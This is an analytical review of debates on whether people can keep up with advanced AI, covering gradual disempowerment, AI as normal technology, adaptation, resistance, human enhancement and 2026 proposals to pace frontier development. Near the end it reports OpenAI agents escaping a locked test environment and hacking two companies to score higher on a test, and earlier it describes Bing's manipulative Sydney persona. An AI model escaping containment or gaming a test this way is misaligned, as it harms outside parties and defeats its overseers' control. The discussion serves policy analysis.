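Ideas have also depended on people to survive. Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs and customs as variants that compete to spread, much as Hendrycks treats AI systems. Harmful ideas have often spread, but a community that adopted a ruinous one tended to lose out to its neighbours, and the idea died out with it. If machines can create ideas and pass them to one another, an idea could survive while ruining the people who hold it. Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, criticises much of Kulveit and colleagues' argument but calls this a great point, since culture has so far had to keep people productive and therefore alive.

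Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, manipulative personality called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online and newspapers reported on them, so Sydney appeared in the text used to train later models. Models from other companies could then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The harm was slight, but the pattern spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

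Speed is a separate problem. Societies develop what Kulveit and colleagues call cultural "antibodies", habits of recognising and resisting harmful ideas and technologies. People have slowly become warier of spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media, but mostly after many had been harmed. AI brings more convincing manipulation, such as realistic fake videos and charming artificial romantic partners. It can also test huge numbers of messages and keep whichever hold people's attention. If new manipulations arrive faster than people learn to recognise the old ones, their defences will always be out of date. The risk remains even if AI produces only what people like, because people can like things that harm them.

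This argument is plausible, but it compares two speeds that Kulveit and colleagues don't measure. AI could also speed up the defence. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which brief conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, an effect that lasted a couple of months. They also warn that too much resistance is dangerous, because people who have learned that any video may be fake and any argument may be a machine's manipulation can start to dismiss accurate information, including good advice about AI.

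### Policy myopia

Governments may fall behind simply because they put visible crises ahead of less visible but more serious risks. For example, a government may know that preventing pandemics does more good than responding to them and still underfund prevention, because voters see the response but not the pandemics that were prevented. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) calls this tendency *policy myopia* and argues that AI could turn it into a permanent loss of human control.

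Sahoo describes a chain of effects. AI systems that select information to hold attention make the latest crisis look even more urgent and human deliberation look slow by comparison, so governments delegate more decisions to machines. Experts on long-term risks leave or move to emergency work, and after some decades governments no longer have the people they need to question the machines. The machines keep operating on the values they were first given, even after the public has changed its mind.

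The core of Sahoo's mathematical model is a rule for how capacity changes from one year to the next:

next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08*D* − 0.09)

Capacity is the ability of people in government to question and change AI recommendations. *D* is the share of decisions they leave to AI, and the 0.09 applies only in years when they don't use their own judgment. If they leave every decision to AI, capacity falls by 17 per cent a year and is below half within four years. In Sahoo's main simulation, it becomes too low to rebuild after 15 to 20 years. With slower or faster rates of decline, this takes between 8 and 50 years. Combining formal ways for people to challenge AI decisions with guaranteed attention to important issues delays it to between 25 and 35 years. Sahoo would therefore give prevention its own constitutionally protected budget and reserve some major decisions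 for people, accepting that both would be inefficient.

Sahoo's equation includes nothing that could make capacity grow, such as training or hiring, so it was bound to produce a decline. Sahoo finds it reassuring that capacity runs out under every set of numbers, but the simulation only shows how long the decline would take if nobody rebuilt capacity. It doesn't support the assumption that nobody would.

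The historical evidence is also shaky. Sahoo reports that American federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered from the financial crisis. That would fit the theory, but he also reports that prevention's share of all federal spending fell from about 86 to about 52 per cent. The federal government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, so $150 billion was roughly a twentieth of the total, not 86 per cent. Policy myopia is familiar enough to take seriously, but Sahoo's figures are weak evidence that AI will make it irreversible.

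### Competition and coordination

Kulveit and colleagues, like Hendrycks, assume that competition punishes companies and countries that keep people in charge. This is less convincing for companies within one country, because a law can impose the same cost on all of them. If every employer must let a person decide on dismissals, none is put at a disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues recommend rules of this kind but expect them to be stopgaps, since the more a rule cuts into profits, the harder companies will try to get around it.

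The assumption is more plausible between countries, because no legislature can impose a common rule on them. It is strongest in war, for the reason Hendrycks gave, and weaker in trade. A cautious country might grow more slowly than its neighbours, but many countries successfully govern themselves beside much richer ones. The cautious country would lose control of its own affairs only if it also faced other pressures, such as military threats or foreign companies buying up its land and energy.

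Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues imagine AI spreading in much the same way everywhere. He expects the European Union, China and the United States to keep regulating it differently, and thinks Europe may absorb job losses better because it has stronger social protections. These differences would let people see which rules work and copy them, but they would not help much if the least cautious country became powerful enough to dictate to the others.

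The other assumption is that people will fail to coordinate even when most of them can see what is happening. Jedlička complains that the theory includes feedback that makes matters worse but none that might correct them, such as organised resistance. Some corrections do not need a worldwide agreement. Cunningham and colleagues report that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Coordination may also get easier. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that rival governments could let AI negotiators see their secrets, work out a deal and then forget everything except the terms.

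Davidson asks why people could not deal with the problems as they emerge, and doubts that handing decisions to AI is necessarily a loss of control. If the AI really does what people want, it might handle complicated problems better than they can and so give them more control over the results. A person who hires a good lawyer has not lost control of the case. This objection is strong if AI works for the public, but weaker if it works for a company or ministry with different interests. A client can also dismiss a lawyer, whereas people may not be able to dismiss a system that runs most of a government.

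Much therefore depends on whether people could regain control. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost both their influence and any realistic way to regain it. American workers waited about half a century for accident compensation, but they could still withhold their labour, and many could vote. People whose labour nobody needed would depend much more on voting, which protects them only while the government and whoever controls its machines accept the results.

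## The view that institutions and tools let people keep up

American workers eventually got accident compensation. People who expect society to keep up with AI think that institutions usually catch up like this, and that AI will change everyday life slowly enough to let them. The best-known case for this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

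Narayanan and Kapoor's category of "normal" technology includes even electricity and the internet, so the word does not mean minor. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, rather than as something like a separate species that determines its own future. They think keeping it under control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They expect the large economic and social effects to take decades, and they describe this as the median outcome without giving probabilities.

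### Four stages between a capability and its effects

A more capable AI system changes little outside the lab until people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor adapted a classic theory of how innovations spread and divided the process into four stages, each with its own limit on how fast it can happen. The examples below, from Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, follow AI programming through all four stages.

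| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers make AI more capable | Large language models, which produce text and code | Unsolved research problems |
| Product development | Companies build something people can use | An AI code editor | Models are unreliable and hard to build on |
| Early adoption | Individuals learn to use the product | People making simple apps with AI | Habits change slowly |
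| Structural change | Organisations, industries and laws adjust | Extreme personalisation | Many parties have to agree |

Narayanan told O'Reilly, a technology publisher, that AI adoption advances differently from AI capabilities because it depends on how fast people change their behaviour and how fast companies outside the AI industry find new ways of doing business. The changes in how companies do business are the hardest to predict. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) observe that users change slowly but fairly predictably, whereas institutional reform may stall indefinitely. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it have become obvious.

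They also warn against confusing diffusion with deployment. A company can deploy a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight by updating a chatbot, but the capability has diffused only when people use it regularly for things that matter. Almost a year after OpenAI first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. In a survey by the American Medical Association, about 12 per cent of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent in 2023.

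Both figures are now old, and some barriers can fall quickly. Hardly anyone used the thinking models when users had to choose them themselves. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. That barrier came from the product's design, so a software update could remove it, but an update can't change malpractice law or the regulation of medical devices.

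Narayanan and Kapoor call the core of their theory a very weak claim, almost a tautology. The claim is that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when developers build it, so people have many chances to intervene in between. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't imply that the effects will take decades. The four stages in their theory could take four years or forty, and the theory is reassuring only if the later stages stay slow.

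Before buying a computer and a dial-up connection in the 1990s, people had often spent years getting used to the internet at work or at a friend's house while prices fell. A new AI capability now reaches everyone at once, and people have to decide straight away whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this change has made diffusion only slightly faster, even though it feels dramatically faster.

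### Human ability includes tools

Whether machines are outgrowing people depends partly on whether human ability includes tools. Narayanan and Kapoor insist that it does. They think human intelligence is special because of people's mastery of tools, including AI, rather than their biology.

The writer Scott Alexander disagreed. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself to superintelligence. He argued that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nothing favoured the best possible performance at modern tasks such as forecasting, so there is no reason to think people are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that he was still treating ability as a property of the brain. They never meant that a savanna-dweller brought to the present could predict an election. A modern forecaster, they said, has much the same brain but also has polls, statistics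 and training, all of which can improve.

This reply refutes Hawking's version of the argument, which considers only genetic change. The fair comparison is then between a machine working alone and trained people working with machines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such people to roughly match machines working alone at forecasting and persuasion, for example.

But people can become more capable together with their tools while contributing less themselves. Pocket calculators made almost everyone better at arithmetic, yet nobody now earns a living by doing sums by hand. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that controlling AI will take up a growing share of people's jobs. People would then have to remain good at controlling it, and the claim about tools does not show that they will.

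### Faster progress inside AI laboratories

The slow stages of diffusion take place mostly in hospitals, law firms and ministries. An AI laboratory that uses its own models to write code is both the developer and the customer. It needs no new law, its staff are unusually keen to try the product, and a computer can check much of the work. Slow adoption elsewhere would not stop AI from speeding up AI research. The journalist Derek Thompson, who admires Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, says the opposing camp expects AI that writes its own code to set off *recursive self-improvement*, in which each system helps to build a better one.

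Part of this objection is plainly right, as METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic suggests. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said that software engineers and AI researchers were the first to face the question of how to adapt, despite all the essays about how lawyers and journalists should.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main answer is that a system could improve its own technical design, but many of the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside that design and would remain. If a model rewrote itself overnight and proposed a better cancer drug in the morning, researchers would still have to give the drug to patients and wait to see whether they lived longer, and a regulator would still have to approve it. A smarter model might choose better candidates and so waste fewer trials, but it couldn't make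 the patients' disease run its course faster.

Some of these bottlenecks are physical, but others last only as long as people keep them. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI's power are, "and should be", external to the systems. For example, a hospital that requires a doctor's signature could drop that rule next year to save money. Hendrycks and Kulveit both expect competition to weaken these limits, and faster-improving AI would make dropping them more tempting.

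Narayanan and Kapoor have become more cautious about claiming that their theory would hold if AI improved itself. In September 2025 they wrote that it would, and admitted only in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. By July 2026 Narayanan had made the exception part of the main claim, telling the Seoul conference that the theory was correct "unless and until" there was some discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He still denied that any milestone in a laboratory could suddenly put everyone out of work.

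Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put measuring self-improvement first on the agenda of their new research organisation, STABL. Like METR, they find that AI lags on open-ended tasks. In their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by AI agents. This is good evidence that AI could not yet do open-ended research alone, but weaker evidence of how much AI speeds up human researchers, since much of their work is coding and experiments that a computer can check.

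Critics also doubt that a slow start is good evidence of what comes later. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. According to a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. This is a sensible test of his theory because it depends on a finished product rather than a model's score. He was still defending the theory in July 2026, so presumably he did not think such an assistant had arrived.

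The bottleneck argument is strongest for changes that millions of people have to make, such as reorganising medicine or office work. It is much weaker for changes that take only a few users, because an army or a criminal gang can use a new capability without waiting for the rest of the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor also make a safety argument, that people can control AI even without making its goals match human ones, but they say readers can accept their economic argument without it. A reader who accepts only the economic argument needs another reason to think that society can cope with misuse.

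### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, propose that society adapt to AI deliberately. Most work on the risks of advanced AI tries to change the AI itself or who can use it, for instance by training a model to refuse dangerous requests. They use *adaptation* to mean changing the rest of society so that the same AI, just as widespread, does less harm. They borrow the distinction from climate policy, where governments cut emissions but also prepare for the warming that happens anyway.

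They expect controls on the AI itself to become less effective as more people can build it. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. Once a small team has a copy of a model, it can also remove the safeguards cheaply. Restrictions block good uses too, because a model that refuses to discuss virology in order to hinder terrorists also hinders medical students.

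Bernardi and colleagues divide harm into three steps, and society can intervene at each. In their main example, a criminal uses AI to send employees of an arms manufacturer *spear phishing* emails, which are fraudulent messages tailored to particular people. The criminal hopes to get into the company's computers and sell weapon designs to a foreign state.

*Avoidance* makes an attack harder or less attractive to attempt. The company can hide the names and contact details of its staff, and the government can make punishment likely enough to deter people. *Defence* makes an attempted attack less likely to succeed. The company can train staff to recognise suspicious emails, install software that warns them, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval. *Remedy* limits the damage after a successful attack. If the company has planted false documents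 among the real ones, the thief may sell a design that does not work. Building a weapon from documents also usually requires people who know the unwritten details, so the government can make working for the buyer less attractive to them.

None of these measures requires changing the AI, and most would also work against a human fraudster. A company could adopt several within months. They work better together than any one does alone, since an attacker who gets past the training still has to find the right files and tell the real ones from the fakes.

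Bernardi and colleagues apply the same scheme to a society that gradually hands its decisions to AI because AI seems more efficient. Avoidance means barring AI from important decisions until it has proved trustworthy, much as regulators require trials of new drugs. For defence, laws could protect whistleblowers and require human oversight, as a 2023 American bill proposed for nuclear launches. The remedy is for a government agency to remove harmful AI decision-makers, as competition authorities intervene against companies.

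The scheme fits less well when the harm is that people have lost control of the government. Arms manufacturers can recover from a theft because the police, the courts and the government can still help them. But the agency that is supposed to remove the AI may depend on that AI. People then have to rely mostly on avoidance and defence, which must come early. Bernardi and colleagues offer their examples as aids to brainstorming and do not claim that the measures would succeed.

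Compensating people for lost jobs also remedies only part of the harm. Bernardi and colleagues note that a person who loses a job to AI could receive more in compensation than the job paid. But the money would not replace whatever standing or influence came with the job.

### The adaptation buffer

Defences are useful only if they are ready in time. Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that society usually gets some warning, because a new capability first appears in a few very expensive systems. The *adaptation buffer* is the period between that first appearance and the capability becoming widely available, when people already know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with it.

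The buffer exists because the best AI systems cost more and more to train, while any fixed level of ability becomes cheaper to reproduce. Toner says that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. She compares this to a world where building a nuclear bomb took less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She concludes that trying to keep a dangerous capability out of everyone's hands indefinitely would be oppressive and ineffective.

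Toner would use the time to prepare. If models will soon help novices attack power grids, governments can warn the operators and help them rework their security, and software companies can use the best models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers do. Against engineered diseases, governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many pathogens. She stresses that she is not an expert in either field and offers these as illustrations.

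Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of a capability, and researchers can lengthen it by learning to forecast the capability earlier, for example by testing how much a model helps novices with the steps of making a biological weapon. In April 2025, Toner judged that the buffer for known pathogens had already begun.

Forecasting works better for some dangers than for others. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the 2021 predictions of Daniel Kokotajlo, another author of *AI 2027*, were very accurate about AI's technical progress but mostly wrong about its social effects. Most observers were surprised by the harm that chatbots have done to some users' mental health, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened by 2025. So the buffer works better against threats that people can describe in advance, such as an attack on a power grid, than against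 the slow social changes that worry Kulveit and colleagues.

A couple of years is also very little time for institutions to change. American states took most of a decade to copy the first workers' compensation laws. A buffer that long is enough to fix software or stockpile masks, but often not to pass a major law and put it into effect. It could also disappear if somebody found a technique that made models already in circulation much better at hacking.

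Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short. If AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil, she would not "particularly like our chances". She also limits the argument to people misusing AI. She is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against an AI takeover, because societies have long experience with criminals using new tools but none with machines more capable than humans.

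### Friction that delays protection

Narayanan and Kapoor count on slow institutions to delay the effects of AI, while Bernardi and Toner's view depends on institutions acting quickly. A hospital that takes years to approve a new diagnostic tool will probably also take years to replace its insecure computers, and attackers have no procurement rules to slow them down. Slow institutions can therefore protect people from harms from ordinary adoption, such as sudden mass job losses, while leaving them exposed to deliberate attacks.

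Knowledge alone does not overcome this friction. Bernardi and colleagues note that governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They also cite reports that Britain's AI Safety Institute had not received access to leading models before their release, partly because it was difficult to coordinate with similar institutes in other countries. Delay can also make a problem much harder to solve, for example if a government responds to job losses only after they have caused widespread anger and economic instability.

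Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still think the speed of human and organisational change limits the transformation more than AI capabilities do, and they value existing institutions as a source of stability. But they now say these institutions need serious reform. They also say that *resilience*, which Bernardi and colleagues define as a society's capacity to adapt, is the most neglected defence against AI risks and must become central.

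Kapoor and colleagues ask, for example, whether drug testing could become faster, perhaps by simulating part of it on computers. People who expect AI to cure nearly all diseases soon tend to ignore clinical trials, and sceptics tend to stop after pointing out that trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who treat existing arrangements as worth preserving for their own sake, and cite the resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers.

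This view is more demanding than the one Narayanan and Kapoor held in 2025, when they wrote that keeping control of AI would not require drastic policies. Kapoor and colleagues now write that adapting to it "will require dramatic institutional change". The two statements are compatible, since a society can control a technology and still use it badly. But slow diffusion is no longer the main reason to expect people to keep up. It gives them time, and how much they benefit depends on whether they use that time to reform their institutions.

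Removing friction selectively is difficult. A faster drug regulator would approve useful medicines sooner, but a general habit of faster approval would also let carelessly made products through. The case for reform is clearest where delay protects nobody, as in securing a hospital network or replacing an outdated air traffic system.

### Resistance and the "social singularity"

People can also respond to AI by fighting it. Jedlička thinks Kulveit and colleagues treat people as mere onlookers, and expects many people to organise. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots two decades later. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, and Jedlička thinks they may be better placed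 to organise than earlier victims of automation.

People's beliefs about AI may matter as much as what it does. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly think a bank is failing withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. Workers may turn against AI if they blame it for layoffs that bad management caused.

Jedlička expects people to take different sides. Employees, suppliers and investors who depend on the AI industry might form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" against the "anti-AI radicals" who have lost their jobs or independence to the technology. Personal attachment to machines could strengthen the loyalists. He cites an experiment in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when separated from their mothers. People who grow up with such companions might defend them, though others might rebel against machines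 that seemed to be running their lives.

The historical cases are good evidence that people will resist but much weaker evidence that they will succeed. The Luddites did not stop the power loom, and Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Screenwriters had more leverage because the studios still needed scripts from them, but strikers keep that leverage only while employers need them.

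Resistance is therefore most likely to work if it begins before machines have replaced the people resisting. Jedlička's most original idea, the *social singularity*, concerns such early responses. It is a sudden break in social life that people cause because they expect the *technological singularity*, a hypothetical point at which AI advances so far that it transforms society. The response has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so protest or slow regulation is not enough. Fear of superintelligence could then lead people to prevent it, making the prediction self-defeating.

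The idea is hard to test because Jedlička does not specify how large a change of direction would count, and he thinks the timing of such upheavals is very difficult to predict. But he does identify a way institutions can change faster than usual. As Ogburn recognised, revolutions and wars can end in months rules that had lasted for generations.

Jedlička and Narayanan both deny that technology dictates what society becomes, but Narayanan expects gradual change, while Jedlička predicts disruption, possibly violent. Jedlička thinks the outcome is open and will differ from country to country. A revolt might halt AI development, or a government might crush the revolt and entrench the existing order for decades. People might also ignore the warnings, and the technological singularity would arrive anyway. He does not rule out the loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which could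 continue for a long time before any revolt interrupted it. Societies have often escaped technological traps by correcting themselves, but Jedlička warns against assuming that they always will, because AI that is smarter than people might disrupt the processes that helped them recover before.

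## Proposals to enhance people or slow machines

Some people want to make humans more capable, or to hold machines back until humans are ready for them. By 2001, long before his BBC interview, Hawking was recommending genetic engineering to raise human intelligence. He also wanted direct connections between brains and computers, so that artificial brains would add to human intelligence instead of opposing it.

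### Merging with machines

The inventor Ray Kurzweil thought that only connecting brains to computers could work. In *Response to Stephen Hawking* (2001), he wrote that genetically engineering future generations would be "absurdly slow", because machines would surpass people by the time the first engineered generation grew up. He argued that altering adults' genes wouldn't help much either, because a DNA-based brain would still use electrochemical circuits, and electronic circuits are, by his estimate, 100 million times faster. Computers can also share what they learn instantly, whereas brains have no port for downloading skills.

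Kurzweil proposed to connect people and machines with *nanobots*, robots small enough to enter the brain without surgery. They would communicate wirelessly with neurons and with one another, at a great many points at once. A person would gain trillions of new connections between neurons, as well as a link to computers that think.

He conceded, though, that merging would keep people level with AI only for "a couple of additional decades", until around the middle of the century. By then the machine part of a merged mind would be so large that the biological part would hardly matter. If such a mind started out half brain and half machine, and the machine part doubled in capacity every year while the brain stayed the same, the brain would supply about a thousandth of the total after ten years and about a millionth after twenty. Slower doubling would only delay this. Employers and armies would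 also have less and less reason to pay for the brain, since a machine without one could do nearly the same work and wouldn't be slowed down by neurons.

Nobody has built Kurzweil's nanobots. The most capable *brain-computer interfaces* today use electrodes that surgeons place in or on the brain, and software that turns the brain's signals into commands. They mainly restore abilities lost to illness or injury. In 2023 a team at Stanford University reported that a woman who could no longer speak clearly because of the nerve disease ALS had produced 62 words a minute through an implant, compared with about 160 in normal speech. Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded, has given paralysed people implants that let them move a cursor by thought.

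Implants help these patients enormously, but healthy people can already use a mouse and talk faster than the implants allow. There is no good evidence yet that an implant can raise a healthy person's reasoning above the normal range. People do get more done by using AI through a keyboard and screen, but this is the ordinary tool use that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, and it doesn't require merging with machines.

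### Choosing embryos

A weak form of genetic enhancement is closer to practical use than Kurzweil's nanobots. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) may have several embryos to choose from. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a *polygenic score*, which adds up the small effects of thousands of gene variants on a trait. The parents could then choose to implant the embryo with the highest score for intelligence.

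Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would raise a child's IQ by 11.5 points on average, compared with choosing at random. They assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among embryos of the same parents. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and 1.54 × 7.5 is about 11.5. This is a maximum because it assumes the genetic test can detect all of the IQ differences among the embryos.

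Real tests detect only some of the relevant genetic variants. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimates that the average gain with the technology of the time was about 2.5 IQ points, and individual results varied widely. In the large families it studied, the child with the highest genetic score for height was usually not the tallest.

Newer scores do better. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, a preprint, describes one that accounts for 16.4 per cent of the differences in fluid intelligence among people in UK Biobank, a large British research database. Parents choosing an embryo need a score that can tell siblings apart, which is harder. Among 4,642 pairs of siblings, a score one standard deviation higher went with a test result 0.355 standard deviations higher. Siblings' scores are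 also only about 0.71 times as spread out as those of the whole population, because just half of the genetic variance lies within families. One standard deviation of IQ is 15 points, so the best of ten embryos would gain about:

1.54 × 0.71 × 0.355 × 15 ≈ 5.8 IQ points

That is more than double the 2019 estimate and half the 2014 one. There may not be much more to gain. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical analysis, puts the upper limit for ten embryos at about 6 points, while the essayist Gwern calculated a limit of 9. Outsiders also can't always check the companies' figures. An *Editor's Note* published in April 2026 on a company's study of such a score warned that nobody could independently verify the score's accuracy without the details of the algorithm. The journal's editors accepted the study anyway because other researchers could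 check its other main findings. According to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a 2026 review, fertility clinics do not offer this screening as standard care, and professional societies have warned that it isn't ready.

Even if every company's figures are right, the gain comes too late to keep pace with machines. A child conceived at the end of 2026 will turn 25 in 2052. If AI time horizons doubled only every 70 months, a tenth of the rate METR found in 2025, they would still double four times by then. Each child also gains only once, whereas developers can train a new model every few months. Six points in 25 years is about a quarter of a point a year, and only families who go through IVF and choose embryos on this basis would get it.

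A more ambitious version would repeat the selection in the laboratory. *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes cycles of sequencing and selecting embryos that would fit several generations into a fraction of the time one child takes to grow up. In theory, this could raise a trait by several standard deviations. It would remove the limit on how much people could gain, but the resulting child would still need about two decades to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom expected ordinary embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, with large effects building up only over several generations.

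Enhancement could still be worthwhile, because slightly more able scientists and officials could do a lot of good without matching a machine. But it could help people manage advanced AI only if that AI took decades to arrive, so this use of enhancement depends on someone slowing AI development first.

### Pacing the frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked for an international effort to make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the US government to help build the tools to slow AI down if this ever became necessary. A few days later, Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive,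 Dario Amodei.

The signatories wanted governments and companies to be able to carry out a slowdown, which they currently can't do reliably. They did not ask for an immediate one. Companies can't rely on a rival's promise to slow down, for instance, if nobody can check whether the rival has kept it. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that without this groundwork, by the time people need to coordinate, it will be too late or they will have to use much worse means.

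A week earlier, on 21 July, OpenAI had given an example of why they might need it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the company revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused its own model training. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to "harden" against new capabilities. Toner wants to use the adaptation buffer for the same purpose.

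The *prisoner's dilemma* in the headline is a standard problem in game theory. Each company might prefer that they all slow down rather than all race, but each gains by going a little faster, whatever the others do. If every company follows that reasoning, they all race.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would bind all AI companies. It would require risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a model's release, or even its training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. When a company finished a model with significantly greater capabilities, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The wait is meant to limit recursive self-improvement,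 because Amodei thinks it could soon be possible for each model to build its successor without human involvement or understanding.

Anthropic also acted on its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to make its models harder to steal and to improve the new model's alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what people intend. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

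### How much time pacing buys

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that if a company delayed a training run by six weeks, dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only 2 to 3 days later. The estimate comes from a model built by the AI Futures Project, the research group that published *AI 2027*, and Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The company's research continues while the training run waits, so the run can start with better methods and make up most of the lost time.

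The waiting period has a larger effect because it interferes with that research. Lifland estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about 2 months and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The second delay is longer because the rule would hold up each new model that helps to build the next. Anthropic's 14-day version, if applied throughout, would delay the two milestones by about 2 and 4 weeks, respectively. All these estimates are medians and are very uncertain.

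The estimate for the six-week delay fairly measures how much it slows AI, but Anthropic mainly aimed to improve security and alignment. If six weeks of work prevented the theft of a powerful model, for example, that could be worth far more than three days. Still, on these figures, such delays seem unlikely to give society time to adapt, since few legislatures could do much with an extra two months.

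Lifland therefore thinks AI companies should pause research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. If negotiations failed, he would have American companies resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He does not want to give up the benefits of advanced AI or let authoritarian states build it first, and he believes people can build it safely.

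The two men disagree mostly about how long it will take to learn to build superintelligence safely. If a few months of careful work would be enough, an American law could provide that time without China's agreement, but if it will take ten years, slowing only American companies would eventually put China ahead. The AI Futures Project is planning for the longer period. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the group's July proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research and spreading power among more companies and countries.

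### A ban, and the case against regulation

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, is the most drastic proposal before Congress. It would outlaw any AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Anyone who tried to evade the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face a "corporate death penalty". The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of leading AI companies backed the bill, but that it had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress.

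Its definition would also be hard to apply. Today's best systems already match people at many kinds of work, so the first test, read strictly, might ban models that millions of people use. The second test fits the danger more closely, but an agency would have to recognise a system's ability to disempower humanity before anyone had seen a system use it.

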